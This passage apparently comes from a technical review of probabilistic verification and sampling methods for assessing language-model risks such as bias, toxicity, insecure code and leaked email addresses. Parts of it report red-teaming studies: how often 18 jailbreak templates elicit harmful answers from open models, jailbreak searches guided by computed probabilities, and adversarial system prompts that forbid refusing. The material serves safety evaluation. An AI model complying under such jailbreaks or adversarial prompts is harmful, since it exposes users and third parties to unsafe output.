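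The positive findings are firmer. For 181 of the 200 prompts, the chain contains a complete string that RDKit rejects, so the model can certainly produce invalid output from those prompts. The average invalid output for the 90 prompts, at least 16.4%, is also substantial.

The paper overstates its result for the other 110 prompts when it says that the model never produces a valid molecule from them. For 16 of them, the chain contains no finished strings, and for the other 94, a valid molecule could be in the unexplored part. The average probability of a valid molecule across all 200 prompts, about 0.038, is low partly because each of these 110 counts as 0.

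### Bias, copyright and sentiment

Gross and colleagues used LLMChecker on Llama 2, the two Gemma models, Mistral-7B, Genstruct-7B and BERT. Each query starts from one of four short openings. They used two of these, the first words of *Lolita* and "Our story", to test for copyright violations and readability. The larger Gemma model's copyright result of 0.33 is the easiest of the results to defend.

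For gender bias, the models continued "The player won because" for five tokens:

| Model | Leans male at some point | Leans female at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0365 | 0.0030 |
| Genstruct-7B | 0.0224 | 0.0011 |
| Gemma, smaller | 0.0020 | 0.0001 |
| Llama 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Gemma, larger | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| BERT | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

In all four models with a non-zero result, the male probability is higher than the female, by a factor of 12 to 20 in three of them. The unexplored probability is large enough to reverse any of these comparisons, but a reversal in all four would be surprising. The sizes of the probabilities are much less certain than the direction of the difference.

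The runs that compare pruning settings on the smaller Gemma model show how uncertain the sizes are. They use the same opening and the same query for male bias, and the first row below repeats the main result.

| α | k | Listed depth | States | Extraction time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 16,913 | 2,662 s | 0.0020 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 499 | 29 s | 0.004 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 2 | 911 | 35 s | 0.004 |
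| 0.9 | 32,000 | 2 | 9,637 | 637 s | 0.005 |

The last three results barely differ, which suggests that a small tree is good enough.

The first row contradicts that. A text that leans male within two or three tokens also does so within five, so the five-token probability must be at least as high as the others, but the published value is at most half as high. Every result is a lower bound, so the true five-token probability is at least 0.0045, the smallest number that rounds to 0.005, and the main result is less than half of it. The likely cause is α = 0.8, which lets the program discard up to 20% of the probability at every step even when k has no effect. A tree of 499 states gave a better answer than one of 16,913 because it discarded less probability.

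The sentiment queries asked how often a four-token continuation of "The exam was" reaches a score of at least 30, or falls to −30 or below:

| Model | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, larger | 0.10 | 0.0003 |
| Llama 2 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |

Gross and colleagues found that Llama 2 was about three times as likely to produce positive text as negative text, yet they conclude that it produced mostly negative text. They may have meant that it was more negative than Gemma. Llama 2 does look that way, with a tenth of Gemma's probability of positive text and ten times its probability of negative text. This comparison is also uncertain, because each tree could have left 34% of the probability unexplored, or more where k cut the selection short.

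In the last experiment, the researchers replaced "player" with near-synonyms and recomputed the probability of male bias. It was clearly higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock". They take this as an exact measurement of how sensitive the models are to small changes in wording. The calculation has no sampling noise, so the trees do differ by the amounts in their chart.

The actual differences between the models may be larger or smaller than the measured ones. With α = 0.95 and three tokens, up to 14% of the probability could be unexplored even if k had no effect. The unexplored share can also change with the wording. If a model has many plausible continuations after "contestant" and few after "athlete", the program discards more after "contestant" and finds less bias for that reason alone. Publishing the unexplored probability beside each result would show whether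 this happened.

### Harmful answers behind refusals

Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Under greedy decoding, no model gave a harmful answer to any of them. They then computed the probability of a harmful continuation for each plain request and for versions of it rewritten with 18 known jailbreak templates, keeping the highest of the 18 values. The last column shows the share of requests for which at least one template produced a harmful answer when answers were sampled.

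| Model | Plain request | Worst of 18 templates | Any harmful sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

The four models look equally safe under greedy decoding, but their computed probabilities for plain requests differ by a factor of about 100. Mistral has by far the highest probability for plain requests but a lower one than either Qwen model for requests rewritten with the templates. Testing only plain requests would therefore be a poor guide to which model is easiest to manipulate.

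Kapoor and colleagues also argue that sampled attacks stop distinguishing between the models, because three models reach 100%. That result is due more to how they scored the samples than to sampling itself. For each request, they drew 100 answers for each of the 18 templates and counted the attack as successful if any of the 1,800 answers was harmful. A model that gave a harmful answer only once in 500 tries would score about 97% on this measure. The sampling results also cover fewer requests than the 100 in the main test. The 76.7% figure matches 23 requests out of 30, and they used 30 for sampling because of the cost.

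#### Judging an answer by its opening

The main reason to doubt the computed probabilities is that the judge model sees so little text. Kapoor and colleagues say their last experiment used the same settings as before (α = 0.99, k = 2 and eight tokens), so these settings probably apply to all the results above. If so, each tree has at most 256 openings of about half a dozen words, and the judge has to decide from such a fragment whether the answer is harmful.

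This could make the figure for Mistral too high if the model begins its refusals by restating the request or saying something agreeable, or too low if it starts with a warning and then complies. Separately, the limit of k = 2 always lowers the figure, because the tree omits any harmful opening that needs a third-choice token.

To test whether the openings are informative, Kapoor and colleagues compared the tree results with independent samples. They combined 30 requests with the 18 templates, giving 540 pairs per model. They sampled 100 answers for each pair and labelled them with a different classifier, HarmBench-Mistral-7B. They then measured the rank correlation, which is 1 if the tree and the samples put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They also calculated how much the harmful rate rises if one picks the template with the highest tree result for each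 request instead of a random one.

| Model | Rank correlation | Increase in harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.716 | 4.93 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.733 | 7.43 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.611 | 2.56 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.534 | 6.73 times |

These are fairly strong relationships for a method that looks at eight tokens. Some of the agreement may come from the templates, since a template that works on nearly every request would score highly on both measures. A regression that controlled for template and request still found a positive association. Applying the template that works best overall to every request would be a useful further comparison. If that raised the harmful rate just as much, a separate tree for each request would add little.

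Each model's starting rate limits the increase it can show in the last column, so the increases don't rank the models by how well the method works on them. A model that already complies 39% of the time under random templates could improve by a factor of at most about 2.56, because no rate can exceed 100%. Mistral's smaller increase may partly reflect a higher starting rate.

The correlations also measure only how the probabilities are ranked. They would be the same if every computed probability were ten times too high, so they can't confirm that 0.211 is accurate. More importantly, all 540 pairs use a jailbreak template, while the 0.211 comes from plain requests, and an opening may predict the full answer better in one case than in the other.

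Kapoor and colleagues also used the computed probability to guide automated searches for jailbreaks. These searches and those guided by a judge model each found some jailbreaks that the other missed. This supports using the probability to decide where to look, which requires less accuracy than measuring risk.

Kapoor and colleagues could easily check the figure for plain requests by sampling complete answers from Mistral to the same 100 requests and labeling them with the second classifier. If the early labels are reliable, at least about one answer in five should be harmful.

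## How does this differ from testing the model's outputs?

Sampling answers from Mistral and counting the harmful ones would be an ordinary output test. It needs only finished texts and an oracle to label them, not a Markov chain or token probabilities. Such a test is usually better when outputs are long and varied. Model checking is more useful when outputs are short and predictable, or when someone needs a bound that can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

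### One output, many outputs, many prompts

The test that takes the least compute checks only the text that greedy decoding produces. For the toy planner this text is PFE, which is ordered, so the planner passes. This test is enough for a product that always decodes greedily. But a product that samples would write unordered plans 13% to 16% of the time, and the greedy test never generates those plans.

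Wadhwa and colleagues analysed Qwen3-4B under both greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 1, which gives an idea of how much a greedy test misses. The greedy output contained insecure code for 85 of 300 prompts and toxic text for 31. With sampling, BEAVER certified 103 code prompts and 52 toxicity prompts as risky, meaning that the probability of a violation is above 10%. So for at least 18 code prompts and 21 toxicity prompts, the greedy output passes even though a sampled output has more than a 10% chance of failing. The true numbers may be higher, because BEAVER left 144 code prompts and 104 toxicity prompts undecided.

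Drawing many outputs for one prompt estimates the same probability that a model checker calculates, but a small sample can easily miss a common failure. The toy planner writes an ordered plan with a probability between 0.8415 and 0.8667, so a tester who draws ten plans has a probability between 0.18 and 0.24 of seeing only ordered plans and missing the failure.

A test set contains many prompts, usually with one output for each. Its score estimates average performance on similar prompts, but it can't show how the failures are spread among them. If 2% of outputs fail, every prompt might have a 2% chance of failing, or the same 2% of prompts might fail every time. With one output per prompt, the score is the same in both cases, though a developer would fix them differently.

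Testing only greedy outputs also misses the probability that the model gives to other outputs, which was 9% for one planner with perfect accuracy. Spieker and colleagues add that accuracy doesn't show why an output failed. A plan that differs harmlessly from the reference counts as an error, just like a plan that grinds a part before shaping it.

### How many samples are enough?

Each sampled output either has the property or lacks it, and the share that have it is an estimate of the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of independent outputs that is always sufficient:

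n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With n outputs, the estimate is within ε of the true probability, except with a probability of at most δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

| Precision (ε) | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 185 |
| ±0.05 | 738 |
| ±0.01 | 18,445 |
| ±0.001 | about 1.8 million |

Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many outputs, but the number of outputs needed doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary or the length of the text. Longer outputs do take more forward passes, so 18,445 outputs of 200 tokens take about 3.7 million. But the number of passes grows only in proportion to length, while a prefix tree grows exponentially.

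Hoeffding's bound has to work for every possible failure rate, so it is often wider than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. If 14 of 100 plans from the toy planner are not ordered, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.079, where 14 or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, to 0.224, where 14 or fewer would have that probability. Those 100 plans take about 270 forward passes. The prefix tree gave an interval less than a fifth as wide after five passes, because the planner has few likely outputs.

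A model can pass every test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If the failure rate is p, all n outputs pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper limit at 95% confidence. A thousand outputs with no failures limit the rate to about 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. If ten plans from the toy planner all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

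These intervals assume that the tester fixed the number of outputs in advance. A tester who recalculates the interval after every output, and stops as soon as it looks favourable, will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

Researchers in formal verification call this approach *statistical model checking*. A program simulates runs of a system, tests the formula on each run, and applies a statistical bound to the results. Spieker and colleagues contrast their pipeline with two tools that estimate probabilities by simulation, UPPAAL SMC and Plasma. Simulation works well for a simple F or G formula but less well for nested ones. To check the rule about painkiller doses and warnings, a sampler would need to generate a new batch of continuations from every dose prefix it reached, whereas backward induction computes the values for all those prefixes at once.

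### BEAVER against a sampling verifier

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling method on three tasks: leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. They tested each of five open models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 300 prompts per task. The budget was 500 forward passes per prompt for email addresses and 2,500 for the other two tasks.

| Task | Certified risky by BEAVER | Certified risky by the sampler | BEAVER's passes per prompt | Sampler's passes per prompt |
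|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked addresses | 768 | 769 | 19 | 250 |
| Insecure code | 592 | 485 | 1,139 | about 1,700 |
| Toxicity | 969 | about 127 | 538 | about 2,400 |

The paper's main claim is that BEAVER certifies as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as the sampler does. That figure matches the toxicity totals across all five models. For individual models, the ratio on toxicity ranges from about 5 for Gemma-3-12B to 23 for Qwen3-30B, for which the sampler certified only four prompts. On insecure code, BEAVER certifies 1.2 times as many prompts as the sampler. On email addresses, it certifies no more than the sampler but needs far fewer passes.

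The sampler in this comparison draws complete outputs and looks up the probability of each one. If a new output satisfies the rule, the sampler adds its probability to the lower bound, and if the output breaks the rule, the sampler subtracts its probability from the upper bound. Repeated outputs change nothing. The resulting bounds are certain, like BEAVER's, but unlike a statistical test, the method ignores how *often* violations turn up, which is the most useful information in a sample.

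Suppose a model has a billion equally likely answers to a prompt, all of them toxic. The budget of 2,500 passes allows at least 78 outputs of up to 32 tokens, all of which would be toxic. The combined probability of 78 outputs is only 78 billionths, so the sampler's upper bound on non-toxic text stays close to 1 and the prompt remains undecided. A Clopper–Pearson interval computed from the same 78 outputs would put the violation rate above 95%.

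Less extreme prompts would also be easy to flag. With 78 outputs, 14 violations are enough to raise the lower end of the 95% interval above 10%. A prompt whose outputs break the rule 30% of the time would produce at least 14 violations in about 99% of tests. BEAVER's bounds put Gemma-3-12B's average probability of a toxic output at 68% or higher. A prompt at 68% would produce about 53 violations in 78 outputs, yet the sampler left 248 of Gemma's 300 prompts undecided.

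A confidence interval can miss the true rate, so with 300 prompts a few false alarms are possible if many of the true rates are just below 10%. Under a stricter rule that flags a prompt only when at least 20 of its 78 samples violate the property, the chance of even one false alarm among all 300 prompts is below 5%. This rule would still catch nearly every prompt that fails half the time.

Neither the pseudocode for the sampler nor the paper's additional experiments include a confidence interval, but one of those experiments helps explain the gap. Wadhwa and colleagues ran a version of BEAVER that chooses its next leaf at random, in proportion to the leaf's probability. For Gemma on toxicity, this version certified 283 prompts as risky, compared with 281 for the usual rule and 52 for the sampler. It used 2.4 times as many passes as the usual rule, but random choice clearly isn't why the sampler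 certified fewer prompts.

The likelier cause is how each method handles prefixes. The random version of BEAVER keeps a tree, so it runs the model only once on each prefix, and it can classify a whole branch as toxic at the first toxic prefix. The sampler's pseudocode labels only complete outputs. If an output is toxic from its third token, the sampler subtracts only that output's tiny probability, although it could subtract the probability of everything that begins with the same three tokens. Storing prefixes would also reduce the number of model passes it needs on the email task, where it spends most of them redrawing the same few addresses.

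The factor of 7.6 therefore measures how much a tree helps someone who requires certainty. It isn't evidence that BEAVER finds more risky prompts than a tester who samples outputs and calculates a confidence interval. On toxicity, such a tester would probably find most of the same prompts.

BEAVER has an advantage when the violation rate is close to the threshold. A tester needs about 3,500 outputs to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 11% from one of 10%. If a few likely outputs hold nearly all the probability, BEAVER can settle the question by adding up their probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues also object that two runs of a sampled evaluation can lead to different conclusions. A confidence interval estimates the size of this variation but doesn't remove it.

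### Where sampling overtakes the tree

The interval widths that Wadhwa and colleagues published for Qwen3-4B allow a fairer comparison. The table below converts BEAVER's forward passes into an equivalent number of sampled outputs, at 32 passes per output, and gives the widest possible 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that number of outputs.

| Task and tolerance | Passes | BEAVER's average width | Outputs for the same passes | Widest sampling interval |
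|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 0.01 | 219 | 0.39 | 6 | 0.76 |
| Code, 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.25 | 36 | 0.34 |
| Code, 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.15 | 191 | 0.15 |
| Toxicity, 0.01 | 82 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity, 0.001 | 561 | 0.22 | 17 | 0.49 |
| Toxicity, 0.0001 | 4,068 | 0.18 | 127 | 0.18 |

With few forward passes, the tree gives a much narrower interval than sampling. One pass on the prompt gives the probability of every possible first token, while one sampled output shows only whether that output fails. By about 4,000 to 6,000 passes, the two methods give equally wide intervals. Beyond that, sampling should give the narrower interval, because every tenfold increase in passes narrows sampling's interval by a factor of about three. On toxicity, BEAVER's last sevenfold increase in passes narrowed its interval by only a fifth.

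This comparison somewhat understates how well sampling performs. Many outputs end before 32 tokens, so the same budget would produce more of them, and the sampling interval is narrower than the table shows when the failure rate is near 0 or 1. However, BEAVER's interval always contains the true probability if the calculation is correct, while one in 20 sampling intervals may miss it. For outputs of several hundred tokens, the break-even point would come much earlier.

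### Searching for part of the probability and sampling the rest

Earlier work on smaller models found the same pattern. In *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) compared three methods of estimating the probability that a chosen event first occurs exactly K steps ahead, using the same number of model calls for each.

The first method was beam search, which adds up the probabilities of the most likely matching sequences and so gives a lower bound on the probability of the query. The second was importance sampling, which draws only sequences that match the query. At each step, the program removes the tokens that the query rules out, rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens, and samples from them. To correct for this restriction, it takes the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at each step, multiplies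 these totals together for each sample, and averages the products over all samples.

The toy planner shows why this helps. Suppose we want to estimate how often a plan ends at exactly the second token. The allowed first tokens are P and F, with a total probability of 0.98, and the only allowed second token is E. A sample that begins with P has a weight of 0.98 × 0.27 = 0.2646, and one that begins with F has a weight of 0.98 × 0.36 = 0.3528. The average weight is 0.2718, which equals the total probability of PE and FE. These weights vary much less than the 0 or 1 that an ordinary sample contributes, so one weighted sample is as informative as about 340 ordinary ones.

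The gain from importance sampling is smaller in practice. Boyd and colleagues report that, for a set of queries to GPT-2, its estimates had a sixth of the variance of ordinary sampling for the same amount of computation. The advantage was smaller for events further in the future.

Their main experiments used four datasets with 29 to 98 kinds of event: product reviews, mobile app use, online courses and the letters in Shakespeare's works. With 1,000 starting points per dataset and K from 3 to 11, beam search became much less accurate than importance sampling on three of the four as K increased. The exception was app use, where the next event is easiest to predict. When the researchers raised the temperature of the app model, beam search failed there too, with a relative error that approached 100% while that of importance sampling approached 0.

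With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the difference appeared after only four steps. With roughly 1,000 model calls per query, beam search had a median error of 82% of the true probability, compared with 13% for importance sampling. Beam search still gave a correct lower bound, but it typically found less than a fifth of the probability.

A hybrid method was the most accurate on all four datasets and at every K. It counts the sequences the search found exactly and uses importance sampling only for those the search missed. Boyd and colleagues had no exact answers for K above 4, so they compared each method with a very large importance sample. The ranking was the same at the lengths they could check exactly.

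The same division would suit an extracted Markov chain. The program could record its discarded prefixes, pick among them in proportion to their probabilities, and let the model finish each text normally. The samples then estimate what share of the unresolved mass U has the property. An error in that share affects the final answer only after multiplication by U, so the number of outputs for a given precision falls by a factor of U²:

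n = U² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

In the toy planner's τ chain, U is 0.0865, so a precision of ±0.01 would take about 140 outputs instead of 18,445. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, where BEAVER's average interval was 0.224 wide, the same precision would take about 930. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test this combination. The result for the sampled part would no longer be certain, but the original certified interval would still hold.

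### Rare outputs

Ordinary sampling works badly when harm occurs once in a million outputs, because a sample of practical size will usually contain no harmful outputs. The importance sampling method of Boyd and colleagues avoids this problem only when the query specifies which tokens are allowed at each step. It can estimate how often a model outputs a forbidden name, but not how often a judge model would rate the outputs harmful, because nobody can list in advance the tokens that make an answer harmful.

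A tester could instead sample outputs from a modified model that complies more readily, and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. With enough samples, the weighted average approaches the original model's probability of producing harmful text, if the modified model can produce every harmful text that the original can. But a harmful text that the modified model rarely writes may have an enormous weight, and until the tester samples one, the estimate can look stable and be far too low.

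The steered search in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* avoids that risk by reporting only a lower bound. A long run of samples with no unsafe outputs can provide an upper bound.

### Sampling prompts and certifying their answers

Unrolling every prompt a released model might receive is as impractical as unrolling every text, so Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on a sample of prompts. Each prompt paired an ordinary request with an adversarial system prompt (a system prompt is the hidden text that comes before a user's message). A program built the system prompts from a persona, such as a database assistant that must restore missing records, and inserted random extra instructions, such as a ban on refusing. This produced 10,000 combinations for email addresses, 4,096 for code and 5,000 for toxicity, and they drew 300 from each set.

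The number of risky prompts in a random sample follows a binomial distribution, so a Clopper–Pearson interval applies. These are the 95% intervals for the share of combinations that BEAVER would certify as risky:

| Model | Leaked addresses | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.45–0.57 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.43–0.54 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48–0.60 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.83–0.91 |
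| Qwen3-30B | 0.47–0.58 | 0.27–0.38 | 0.26–0.37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.45–0.56 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.90–0.96 |

The models' toxicity rates differ clearly, while their intervals for email addresses all overlap. Qwen3-4B has the lowest toxicity rate but is close to Gemma on code, so a single safety ranking would be misleading.

Only the lower end of each interval applies to the true share of risky prompts, because prompts that BEAVER left undecided count as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on code, 103 prompts were risky and 143 were undecided. If all 143 were risky too, the upper end would be about 0.86 instead of 0.40.

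The intervals also depend on the set of prompts. The code prompts come from only 32 pieces of code, combined with many system prompts. The result covers new combinations of the same pieces, but not other code or the prompts of ordinary users, who seldom write jailbreaks. A company could repeat the calculation with a random sample of its own traffic.

Sampling could replace BEAVER in this design, but it would need more than one output per prompt. A single output per prompt would estimate the average violation rate over all prompts, while the table concerns the share of prompts whose violation rate exceeds 10%. Measuring that share requires either many outputs for each prompt or a bound on each prompt's violation probability.

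Wadhwa and colleagues used a similar mixture for reasoning models, whose drafts are too long to unroll. They sampled 50 drafts for each of ten prompts per task and applied BEAVER only to the answer after each draft, up to 32 tokens. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, nine of the ten code prompts and seven of the ten toxicity prompts were risky after some drafts and safe after others. Testing one draft per prompt would often have given the opposite verdict.

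The answer's interval is certain for a fixed draft, but the overall result for a prompt still has sampling error. By Hoeffding's bound, 50 drafts determine the average violation probability only to within about 0.19, and the width of each answer's interval adds to that. If drafts take a lot of compute to generate, unrolling a short answer extracts more information from each one than sampling a single answer. It may be better to generate a larger number of complete samples if drafts take little compute.

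### Access to the model

Unrolling requires next-token probabilities, so Wadhwa and colleagues exclude models available only through an API, and Kapoor and colleagues chose open-weight models. The sampler in the BEAVER comparison also needs these probabilities, but a tester who calculates a confidence interval needs only the generated text.

A program could build a partial tree with only partial access to the model. If an API returned the 20 most probable tokens with exact probabilities and accepted any unfinished answer as a starting point, the program could follow those tokens and send the rest to a sink. The certified interval would still be valid. This would not be possible if the API did not accept unfinished answers, whatever probabilities it returned.

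Sampling also tests more of the product. A deployed chatbot may filter its answers, search the web or rewrite a user's prompt, and a sampled answer reflects all of these steps. A Markov chain extracted from the network leaves them out. Leaving them out can be an advantage for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters.

| Method | When it is the better choice | Access needed | Main weakness |
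|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | The product always decodes greedily | Text | Misses all other outputs |
| Test set, one output per input | The goal is an average over many inputs | Text | Hides how failures are spread across prompts |
| Many samples and a confidence interval | Outputs are long or varied, or the model is behind an API | Text | Can't rule out failure rates below about 3/n |
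| Prefix tree with a certified interval | Outputs are short and predictable, or the bound must be certain | Token probabilities | Wide interval when probability is spread out |
| Prefix tree plus samples of the remainder | The tree resolves much of the probability but not enough | Token probabilities | The narrower interval is no longer certain |
| Importance sampling | The property is rare and fixes the allowed tokens at each step | Token probabilities | Doesn't fit properties that need a judge |
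| Steered search | The goal is to find examples of rare harm | Token probabilities and hidden layers | Gives no useful upper bound |
| Sampled prompts or drafts, certified answers | Answers are short but prompts or drafts vary widely | Token probabilities | Covers only the distribution sampled |
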